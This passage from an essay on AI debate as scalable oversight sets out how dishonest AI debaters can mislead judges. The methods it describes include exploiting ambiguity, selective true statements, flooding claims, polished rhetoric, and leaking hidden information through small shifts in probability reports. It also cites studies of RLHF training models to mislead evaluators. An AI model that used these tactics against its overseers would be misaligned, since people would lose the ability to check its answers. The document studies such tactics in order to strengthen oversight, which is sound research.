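P(honest side wins) = *f* · *g* · *j*

If finding the flaw, explaining it, and judging the explanation correctly each succeed 90% of the time, the honest side wins 73% of debates. Out of a hundred debates, it loses ten because it misses the flaw, nine because it cannot explain it, and about eight because the judge errs. A perfect judge would raise its win rate only to 81%, though someone who saw only the verdicts might blame the judge for all 27 losses.

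A dishonest debater can lower all three probabilities at once. If it steers to a step where *j* is 40%, the honest side's win rate falls to 32%. If it also lengthens the argument until the opponent finds the flaw only half the time, the rate falls to 18%. In practice the probabilities are unlikely to be independent. A concept unfamiliar to the judge takes longer to explain and gives him more chances to misunderstand the explanation.

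### The OpenAI debates and their rules

The OpenAI team began with loosely structured debates in which people took turns writing up to 350 characters, and showed the transcripts to online workers. The workers judged poorly, so the team brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still did not work reliably. The team then set a target for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

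Most of the later questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters could reliably get right, and it tested new rules mostly on its own members. Its observations are therefore good evidence that these tactics exist, but not of how often they would succeed on ordinary questions.

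Under the 2020 rules, each debater supports its position with two to four claims, then objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and this continues until nothing is in dispute or the debate reaches a set depth. The judge decides the whole debate by ruling on the last objection. Barnes and Christiano added other rules in response to tactics they had seen.

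| Dishonest tactic | Rule against it | What the judge must still get right |
|---|---|---|
| Evading questions and leading the debate away from weak points | Each round concerns a single claim and an objection to it | The final claim and objection |
| Combining true claims into a misleading case | Debaters may argue about whether the claims support the answer | Whether the inference holds |
| Shifting between meanings of a term | Debaters may cross-examine an earlier copy of the opponent | Whether the opponent's statements conflict |
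| Returning to the same question without end | A debater pays part of its score to choose where the debate goes next | The step on which the debate stops |

The second rule only partly deals with the courier example. Unlike the older rules, it lets the honest critic dispute the inference from three true sub-claims to 45 km/h. But it also moves the debate directly to the step the judge assesses least reliably.

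Another rule concerns claims about probability. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater gives that figure while its opponent says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whichever figure was closer to the outcome, the overstatement wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. The debater that overstates then gains 0.02 points over its opponent each time the claim is true and loses 5.3 each time it is false. Over a hundred such claims, it gains about 2 points and loses about 10.6. This rule deters overstatement only if the judge notices the two false claims. If he accepts those as well, the debater that overstates gains points on every claim.

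The team also screened its judges, accepting people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. This should have reduced errors from inattention while keeping judges who found physics confusing, including those with mistaken beliefs about it.

### Cross-examining a copy of the debater

The rule against shifting definitions depends on being able to copy the debaters, which are software. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment. The opponent can later question the copy about what the statement meant and show the judge the answer. The copy has no information about which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it cannot tailor the meaning to avoid that attack.

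Barnes and colleagues give an example in which the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). There are three primes up to 5, so the debater needs two more "between 5 and 10". There is only one, 7, unless "between" includes 5, in which case the debater has counted 5 twice. Without cross-examination, the debater could use whichever meaning its opponent was not attacking. Under cross-examination, the dishonest debater's copy answers that "between" means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then disputes the claim that this range contains two primes, and wins.

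A dishonest debater is unlikely to benefit from making its copies answer at random, because the rules let the opponent question them about ten times. If each copy picks one of two meanings by coin toss, the chance that all ten agree is 1 in 512, so the honest debater will almost always have a contradiction to show the judge. If the copies refuse to commit to a meaning, the honest debater can show the judge that refusal instead.

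Human debaters cannot be copied, so the team asked them to agree beforehand on how they would answer. If an answer still came as a surprise, they could replay the debate from the round in question.

Cross-examination does not help when the judge misreads a clear statement. Suppose the dishonest proposer says that the courier averages 45 km/h, and every copy correctly defines "average speed" as total distance divided by total time. The honest critic then has no contradiction to show. The critic has narrowed the debate to a single precise false claim, as the rule intends, but the judge still believes it.

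A judge can also see a contradiction where there is none. Under the rules, the judge assumes that one debater is entirely honest, so convincing evidence of a lie decides the debate. The questioner can also choose which answers to show. Suppose an honest debater's copies phrase an answer badly 5% of the time, so that the judge would think the debater had changed position. A dishonest questioner that asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one such answer. The honest debater can explain the wording, but it then relies on the judge to understand the explanation.

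### Failed debates before a model judge

Four years later, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) traced the causes of 24 wrong verdicts by a model judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, played both debaters and the judge. Half of the debates were about logic problems from ProntoQA, and half were about questions from TruthfulQA.

| Main cause of the wrong verdict | ProntoQA | TruthfulQA |
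|---|---|---|
| The judge made a logical error | 11 | 1 |
| The question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater read it to suit its answer | 0 | 6 |
| The judge was inattentive, and the dishonest debater drew it to part of the question | 0 | 2 |
| The honest debater argued poorly | 1 | 2 |
| The judge needed outside information | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

The counts cover only failures, and the debates themselves may have caused some of the errors. On tasks where this judge had the same information as the debaters, it was less accurate after a debate than when it answered alone.

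The ProntoQA failures come closest to pure judge error. The researchers made each wrong answer by reversing the statements in a correct chain of reasoning, so that "is" became "is not". The flaws were therefore plainly visible, and the losing debater often pointed them out. A debater that could predict which inferences this judge got wrong could have beaten an opponent that made no mistakes.

The six ambiguous TruthfulQA questions are closer to the iceberg debate, except that the ambiguity was in the question rather than in a debater's statements. Cross-examining a copy of a debater would therefore only have confirmed that each side read the question differently. Barnes and Christiano had met this problem in their physics debates and added another person, the question-definer, who told the debaters what the question meant but did not see the debate. This works when somebody has the authority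 to say what a question meant, but the dishonest debater can still look for an ambiguity that nobody thought to ask about.

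## How rhetoric, confidence and framing change a judge's error

A judge's error on a step depends on how the two sides present it. A dishonest debater can therefore look for a step the judge already assesses unreliably, or make an ordinary step harder to assess through wording, the order of arguments, and the facts it supplies or leaves out.

Presentation does harm only if it helps the false side more than the true side. Suppose polish, a fluent and confident style, changes a hypothetical judge's error on some class of step as follows.

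| | Dishonest debater plain | Dishonest debater polished |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest debater plain** | 20% | 35% |
| **Honest debater polished** | 10% | 28% |

Each debater wins more often with polish, whatever its opponent does. Training will therefore push both towards it, and the judge's error will rise from 20% to 28%. If the bottom right cell were 20% instead, the effects of the two debaters' polish would cancel out. At 15%, polish would help the honest debater more than the dishonest one, and the designers of the debate should welcome it.

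Experiments in which only one side speaks can show that presentation sways people, which corresponds to the rise from 20% to 35%, but they cannot fill in the bottom row, where the honest side uses the same methods.

### Judging experts by how they argue

Before AI debate existed, the philosopher Alvin Goldman described the judge's position in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), where he asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice cannot check many of the experts' premises or tell whether those premises support the conclusion, but he can watch the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman allows the novice to take this as a sign that the first knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

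A smooth answer is evidence that an expert is right only to the extent that experts who are right answer smoothly more often than experts who are wrong. Suppose experts who are right answer smoothly 80% of the time and experts who are wrong do so 40% of the time. A smooth answer then doubles the odds that the speaker is right. If experts who are wrong learn to answer smoothly 80% of the time too, a smooth answer is no longer evidence, and a novice who still doubles the odds will be misled. Goldman himself warns that polish can make skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses seem better informed than they are.

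His novice can also rely on other evidence, such as the experts' credentials, track records and interests, and the opinions of other experts. A judge in an AI debate has much less of this evidence, because the two debaters are often copies of the same model with identical records, and the rules give both the same interest in winning.

Language models' insincere arguments can also be rated higher than their sincere ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models repeatedly, and in varied wording, for their views on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They kept the 145 questions on which every model answered consistently, then had the models debate them with a fifth model as judge. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But when a sixth model compared individual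 arguments by the same debater, it rated those that went against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. A judge who relied on these qualities would lean towards claims that the debater did not believe. The questions had no correct answers, so the study did not measure judges' accuracy.

### Confident tone

People have some reason to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, because a person who is often confidently wrong loses credibility. But a debater loses credibility for overconfidence only when the judge notices it.

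The evidence that a confident tone persuades people is mixed. Some of it comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which measured how far a single speaker can move a listener. In three of its four experiments, people recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The persuader was either an AI or a human, and the researchers did not tell participants which. The table compares each group's effect with that of a chat about a neutral topic.

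| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare. For the coaching, 43 of them spent about eight hours using a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

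The AI used fewer intensifying words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its lead, so it did not win by sounding more confident. An earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, linked an AI's advantage over paid human persuaders partly to extreme wording. Tone may therefore matter only with some models and tasks.

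### Length and the number of claims

The AI's lead depended much more on how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

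Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular listener, or people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case.

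These results concern human listeners and their opinions about policy, so they do not show that presentation makes anyone accept a false step. Much of the AI's advantage also came from writing faster than a person can, and two AI debaters would both have that speed. The effect faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but that would not help a judge who decides as soon as the debate ends.

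Even with equal word limits, a dishonest debater can make more claims than its opponent has room to refute. Suppose a false claim takes 20 words to make and 60 to refute, and each side has 300 words. The dishonest debater can make 15 false claims, and its opponent can refute only five of them. If the judge applies the one-flaw rule, the extra claims only give the honest side more to attack. But if the judge goes by overall impression, the ten unanswered claims may count for more than the five refutations.

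### Fluent arguments for wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often better presentation leads people to approve wrong answers. The paper studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Because human ratings are expensive, training usually uses an automatic score in their place.

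The researchers used two small models, one for questions about long stories and one for programming problems. For the stories, 35 people had three minutes to choose between two answers after reading the model's argument for one of them, and could consult the story. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the code was correct, and could run their own tests. The table gives the share of wrong answers that these people approved before and after the models' training, counting only questions that the model got wrong both times.

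| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on human ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved with training. The evaluators did not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

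The judges' comments suggest that they made more mistakes because training made the arguments more consistent and their selected or invented evidence more convincing. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. On the story questions, the judges also said they were completely certain of more wrong answers after training. This is evidence against using a judge's confidence to filter out errors, although the payment scheme discouraged judges from admitting they were unsure.

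Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later challenged the training setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of training examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model, which scored the answers, did not see the stories at all. The trained model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

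They then repeated the simulated training for one of the three settings, using the full stories, a newer model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer raised its reward while lowering accuracy. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. The missing text therefore may not explain the whole result. They did not repeat the human study.

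In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that training software often shortens inputs. They had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long text.

The dispute is mainly about whether ordinary training produces misleading arguments. However it is resolved, the experiment shows that people's error rate on wrong answers can rise by about 24 points when the arguments for those answers improve. Nobody argued the other side, so the experiment does not show how much of that rise an opponent could have undone.

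The critique also suggests that a debater is most likely to learn rhetoric when it has little to gain from being right. This was true of the model in the original experiment, because neither it nor its reward model had the facts. The same may be true at a weak step, where the judge is no more likely to reward a correct claim than a false one.

### Speaking last

The last speaker can choose its points after seeing everything its opponent wrote, and it can raise an objection that nobody answers. Carro and colleagues tested this in their 2025 experiments with a model judge. In one format, the debaters wrote their arguments at the same time. In the other, the second debater read the first one's argument before replying. Each pair of models had 290 debates, so the second speaker would have won about 145 if order made no difference. It won significantly more than that in five of the six pairs.

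The design allows another explanation. The first speaker read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own, then chose which side to defend. It often changed sides to suit this judge, and the second speaker got the other side. But the actual judge did not play the part described. If the judge model shared the debaters' original views, the second speaker often defended the side the judge already preferred.

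Randomizing the speaking order can balance out an order effect. Suppose a judge's error is 30% when the false side speaks last and 10% when it speaks first. If a coin toss decides the order, the average error is 20%. But if the critic always has the last word, the judge errs 30% of the time whenever the critic is dishonest. Always giving the proposer the last word would give a dishonest proposer the same advantage.

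### The judge's prior belief

A judge who starts out believing a false claim too strongly can weigh an honest argument correctly and still rule for the false side, as in Kovařík and Carey's model of a false prior. The dishonest debater could then win without making any argument.

The model judge in the 2025 experiments seems to have relied heavily on its own views. It favoured the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, even as the researchers changed the debaters and the sides they defended. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence of prior beliefs, but some sides may have had better arguments, for example in the debate over whether a student should search for answers online during an exam.

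Debaters can also adapt to a judge's beliefs. When the prompt described a judge who disagreed with the debater, the debater often switched to the side that judge would favour, but it rarely switched when the prompt didn't describe the judge. Formats in which debaters choose their own answers rely on the true answer being the easiest to defend, but a debater that knows the judge holds a false belief may do better by defending that belief.

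People can change their first opinion. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of participants who initially opposed the policy they discussed supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. A capable debater might therefore correct a false belief, or instil one if dishonest. Two-sided debates before human judges are a better test of whether confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, persists despite an opponent's arguments.

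### Misleading with true statements

A debater can mislead a judge without saying anything false. Suppose a medicine reduces the risk of a complication from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. A debater arguing that most patients would notice a benefit can truthfully say that the medicine halves the risk. The judge may picture a large benefit, although the medicine prevents only one complication per 10,000 patients. The debater can also mislead the judge by accurately describing three trials that favoured the medicine and leaving out seven that did not.

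Rules against false statements do not stop a debater from misleading the judge with a selection of true ones. The judge errs in what he infers from the statements, and he would infer something different if he knew how the debater had selected them. An honest opponent can supply the missing figures or trials if it knows about them and has room in the debate to present them.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this freedom to choose among true statements. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe. It can do so truthfully while choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe, but he also learns something about the cause, which nobody asked him to decide.

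The formal model uses a debate about a long calculation. At each step, a debater reports the probability that the next bit is 1, and its opponent checks the report by sampling. Sampling is imprecise, so the opponent has to tolerate small differences. A debater that knows the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question can raise every reported probability slightly if the answer is yes and lower it by the same amount if the answer is no. Each report stays within the tolerance, but together they reveal the answer.

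Holland and colleagues measure the information that the judge could extract as

I(*Q*; *V* | *X*)

where *X* is the question under debate and *V* is everything the judge sees. The measure is in bits and equals zero if the transcript reveals nothing about *Q*. They prove that the amount disclosed grows at least in proportion to

*h* · min{1, Δ²*T*}

Here *h* is the initial uncertainty about *Q*, and *T* is the number of steps. Doubling *T* doubles this quantity until it reaches its limit, and doubling the shift quadruples it.

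In practice the channel may be very narrow. Even in the most favourable case, the largest shift proven to have almost no effect on the debater's chance of winning is about 1/2,400. At that size, Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. The proof also assumes that no step is almost certain to come out one way. Choosing which facts about a bridge to mention could disclose far more per statement, but the theorem does not measure that.

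A partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge a persistent lean across many reports, even if each report is acceptable on its own. If the judge checks a window of *W* steps, the smallest lean he can detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√*W*, so in 100 steps he can detect a lean a tenth as large as in a single step. In one model, an honest debater defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose lean is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. This remedy requires the judge to do more checking.

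The theorem concerns what a judge could learn from a transcript when the verdict is correct, so it does not show that true statements produce wrong verdicts. It also measures the information available to the judge, not whether he notices it or interprets it correctly. The hint about the bridge could contribute to an error only if he later had to decide who was at fault and gave the hint too much weight.

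### When the opponent names the trick

An honest opponent can tell the judge that the other side has quoted a relative risk, buried a weak point under many claims, or left out seven trials. If the judge then corrects for the trick, the dishonest side gains no lasting advantage from it.

There is little direct evidence on how well naming a debater's flaw or trick works, and what exists is not very encouraging. It did not reliably persuade human judges in the iceberg debate, and it often failed with the model judge in the ProntoQA debates. Neither example shows how often it succeeds.

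Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. An opponent in a debate could give a stronger warning by explaining what is wrong with a message, not just who wrote it. In their own experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among listeners who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Knowledge of the subject may therefore help people resist a persuasive speaker, but a debate judge usually knows less than the debaters.

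A dishonest debater can also accuse an honest one of burying the judge in claims when the answer is detailed, or of summarizing selectively when the summary is accurate. If honest debaters are accused this way as often as dishonest ones, an accusation alone is no evidence that the accused debater is dishonest.

A judge can assess a claim better when the opponent's reply includes something he can check. If one debater says "it halves the risk" and the opponent replies that the risk falls from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, the judge has the figures he needs. If the opponent says only that the other debater sounds too sure, the judge still has to decide which of two confident speakers to believe.

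## What debates before human judges have measured

A debate can help a judge by presenting evidence or by explaining what it means. In the first controlled studies with human judges, only the evidence seemed to help. Their questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, with short quotations in support. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to consult the story. The judges did worst with only the story and best when they also saw the quotations but not the arguments.

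The two writers had not answered each other, which might explain why their arguments didn't help. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. The researchers kept the better-performing half of 32 pilot judges and gave them five minutes per judgment. These judges were right 72.2% of the time after both rounds and 74.8% of the time without any arguments, but the difference was not significant. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges could expect to earn more by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments.

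### Hiding the story from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) let only the debaters read the story. The judge saw their arguments and any passages they quoted. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two formats were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 4% of such experiments (p = 0.04).

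When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were no more accurate in debates (78%) than in consultancies (80%), partly because the model was a poor liar. AI consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 13% of the time, while dishonest human consultants deceived them 40% of the time. Judges' accuracy against an unskilled liar is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy against a skilled one.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan and colleagues (2024), repeated the comparison with a stronger AI debater. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the most persuasive one. Twenty-one people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. The advantage of debate was clear when judges read a finished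 transcript (p = 0.001) and weaker when they could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make judges of debates more accurate.

### Why persuasive debaters went with accurate judges

Khan and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. They showed this mainly with model judges, but human judges were also less accurate with two less persuasive AI debaters.

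This is probably because persuasion in these debates depended heavily on finding good quotations. Software marked each quotation that matched the story, so a debater could not pass off an invented passage. The story usually contains better support for the right answer, so the honest side gains more when both debaters get better at searching it. In tests with model judges, accuracy was highest when debaters could only quote and lowest when they could only argue. In consultancy, nobody else could supply the passages that a dishonest consultant left out, and more persuasive consultants made the model judges less accurate.

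Khan and colleagues limit their results to debates with verifiable evidence, so the advantage may not hold for questions like the courier's average speed.

Both research teams read the debates that judges got wrong and recorded the causes. A single wrong verdict could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of a wrong verdict in debate | Human debaters, 2023 | AI debaters, 2024 |
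|---|---|---|
| Honest side used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Honest side did not properly answer its opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Judge was inattentive | 38% | 25% |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 29% | 5% |

In the 2024 study, poor use of evidence by the honest side contributed to more than twice as many errors as the judge's inattention.

False intuitions come closest to the weak steps a dishonest debater could exploit. In the 2023 debates, dishonest humans appealed to the judge's false intuition in about seven of roughly two dozen failures. The AI debaters rarely won this way, although the two teams defined the category slightly differently. Michael and colleagues warn that their human debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up too easily. If so, some of the judges' accuracy came from the dishonest debaters' mistakes.

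### When judges defer to the AI

Consultancy was a weak baseline for debate in both studies. The researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer about half the time, so a judge who always believed it would do no better than chance. A good model that chooses its own answer is usually right, so always accepting its answer is a much harder baseline to beat. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write in *Confirmation Bias* that they know of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges outperformed a leading model answering on its own.

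Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an encouraging earlier result. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. In 399 of these conversations about exam-style questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before answering correctly and 5.6 before answering wrongly. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The pattern is not conclusive, because people may also talk longer about harder questions.

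This strategy can produce a high score without any oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, so he is right 70% of the time. The model is right 75% of the time, and is no less accurate on the questions he doesn't know. If he copies its answer whenever he doesn't know, he scores 85% without assessing any arguments. On the questions too hard for him, he gets the same score as the model and catches none of its errors.

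Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult questions with the help of GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw a one-turn debate, in which the model argued once for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time, people who only chatted with it 69%, and people who also saw the debate 73%. The model did significantly better than the people who only chatted with it, but not significantly better than those who also saw the debate. The debates may have helped a little, but people who saw them still did no better than if they had copied the model's answers.

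In the main experiment, which involved no debate, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to investigate. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others (p = 0.19) and 75% for GPT-4 alone.

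The research made people more confident in the model's answers, including its wrong ones, although their confidence rose more when the model was right. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the answer. That is good evidence only if the research would probably have exposed an error. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right. Finding no contradiction should raise confidence to about 94% if checking would expose 80% of wrong answers, but only to about 77% if it would expose 10%. Experts thought only 39% of the model's suggestions for checking its wrong answers were likely to help a non-expert.

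An opponent might have corrected some of these errors by pointing out the contradiction. But the result suggests a bias that a debate may have to overcome when judges know, or think they know, which answer the model favours.

### Judges who begin with a false belief

The judges in the hidden-story studies had little reason to favour either answer before the debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instead recruited people with differing beliefs about COVID-19, who were right 70.1% of the time with debate. Carro and colleagues (2026) also tested judges with mistaken beliefs and reported a larger gain from a lower starting point.

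Their experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the general topic. For example, a person who thought that supersonic aircraft had never existed would probably also get more specific questions about them wrong. In the debate conditions, each person chose between two specific claims, read a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. The p-values below allow for the number of comparisons the researchers made.

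| What participants did | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate and judged the same claims | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate and judged related claims | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Questioned a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Read a debate before a discussion with two AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

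Only the first of these gains is statistically significant. The percentages in that row fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. The later score alone is not clearly better than chance. Some of the gain may reflect the group's unusually low starting score, because people who are partly guessing tend to score closer to 50% when asked again. But accuracy also rose in the two groups that read a debate before a discussion, so debate probably did help on average.

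Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to related claims. After a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft, for example, they might ask about an accident involving one. Accuracy on the new question was 58.4%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 49% to 67%, so the result could be due to chance.

They take the similarity to the first group's 57.6% as a sign that the benefit transfers. However, the data are compatible with judges doing anything from 13 points worse to 15 points better on the related claim, so the experiment doesn't establish that debate corrects the underlying belief. A judge may accept one correction and still be misled when a dishonest debater moves to a related claim.

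Group voting was most accurate when the researchers weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence. With this weighting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). Discussion did not reliably improve accuracy further.

### Why none of these results measures worst-case error

The table compares how far each experiment went towards testing the judge's weakest points.

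| Study | Errors reported by question? | Debaters optimised against these judges? | Could they choose the disputed step? | What did the judge lack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Yes, with three judges each | Bonuses for persuading judges, but no training | No, each side made one argument | Time to read the text |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | No, only averages | Bonuses, larger for defending wrong answers | Partly, in one reply | Time to read the text |
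| Michael and colleagues | No, only averages and causes of errors | No training, but debaters saw the judge's probabilities each round | They chose their points, but the judge ruled on the whole answer | The text |
| Khan and colleagues | Yes, with four to eight verdicts each per format | No, a model selected the arguments | They chose their points, but the judge ruled on the whole answer | The text |
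| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | No, only averages | No | No, the model argued once for each answer | Subject knowledge and skill |
| Recchia and colleagues, main experiment | Only the overall variation | No debaters | No debate | Subject knowledge and skill |
| Carro and colleagues | No, only averages | No, debaters did not know the judge's beliefs | They chose their points, but defended fixed claims | Subject knowledge |

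The two hidden-story studies give the best evidence that debate can raise average accuracy, by about ten points over consultancy. But their questions largely excluded the errors that a determined opponent would look for, because the researchers kept only questions that every earlier reader with unlimited access to the story had answered correctly. This gave them reliable answers to score against, but it removed questions that people get wrong even with all the facts, which would probably have included the courier question.

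No one in these studies repeatedly searched for steps that the judges would misjudge. The writers and debaters wanted to win, but the researchers gave them the questions and assigned their answers, so they had less room to steer toward such steps than debaters have in recursive debate.

The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues suggests how much an opponent might gain by choosing the questions. In their statistical model, questions varied about three times as much as participants did, partly because the AI's answer was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Participants typically ended up assigning a probability of about 77% to the right answer on a question of average difficulty, but the model implies about 38% on a question two standard deviations harder. If difficulty follows a bell curve, only about one question in 40 is that hard, so these questions barely affect the average.

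A few verdicts per question are not enough to identify the questions that judges are most likely to get wrong. Suppose a set has 47 questions, six people judge each one, and every judge has a 12% chance of error on every question. At least half of the judges will be wrong on about one question by chance. A dishonest debater who chose that question would gain nothing, because the next judge would still have a 12% chance of error. The 2026 study provides even less information about individual questions, because it spread its participants across 100 specific claims.

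### How to search for the errors an opponent could use

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argue that only experiments with people can resolve uncertainties about human reasoning, emotion and bias. AI systems at the time were too primitive to hold many interesting debates, so Irving and Askell proposed starting with human debaters (quoted in Packt Hub). That way, researchers could learn about judges before capable AI debaters existed. Today's models argue well enough for researchers to use both human and AI debaters.

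An experiment on judges' worst-case error could begin with steps whose correct answers experts have established. It should include some that people often get wrong even with all the facts. Judges would first assess a random sample of these steps after hearing both sides, which would give their average error in debate. Dishonest debaters would then choose which steps to dispute and how to present them, see whether each attempt worked, and try again. The honest debaters would need as much practice and as strong an incentive to win. Otherwise, the experiment might mostly measure how poorly the honest debaters used evidence.

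For the judge with a 2.5% average error, the researchers would need repeated verdicts on each step to identify the weak ones. Suppose they screen 500 natural steps, including ten weak ones that each judge gets wrong 60% of the time. With one verdict per step, they would see about 12 errors, half of them on steps that are not weak, and could not tell which were which. If they instead collected ten independent verdicts per step and kept every step that at least half the judges got wrong, they would catch about eight of the ten weak steps and almost never include any others.

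That screening would take 5,000 verdicts. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 across all phases of their project, so an experiment of this size is feasible. A debater that learned from its early attempts might need far fewer, because it could focus on the kinds of step that had already fooled a judge.

The researchers would then test the selected steps and presentations on new judges, with honest debaters free to reply. This would exclude steps that had looked weak only by chance. If the new judges erred on 55% of the selected steps and 3% of a random sample, the difference would show how much the opponent had gained by selecting steps. Testing the same steps without the honest reply would show how many errors the reply prevented.

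The researchers should also report how the error changes as the dishonest debaters make more attempts. If the error is still rising when the experiment ends, they have not found the worst case. Even if it levels off, the measured error is only a lower limit on the worst case, because a more capable opponent might find steps these debaters missed.

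## What happens when debaters are optimised against a fixed judge

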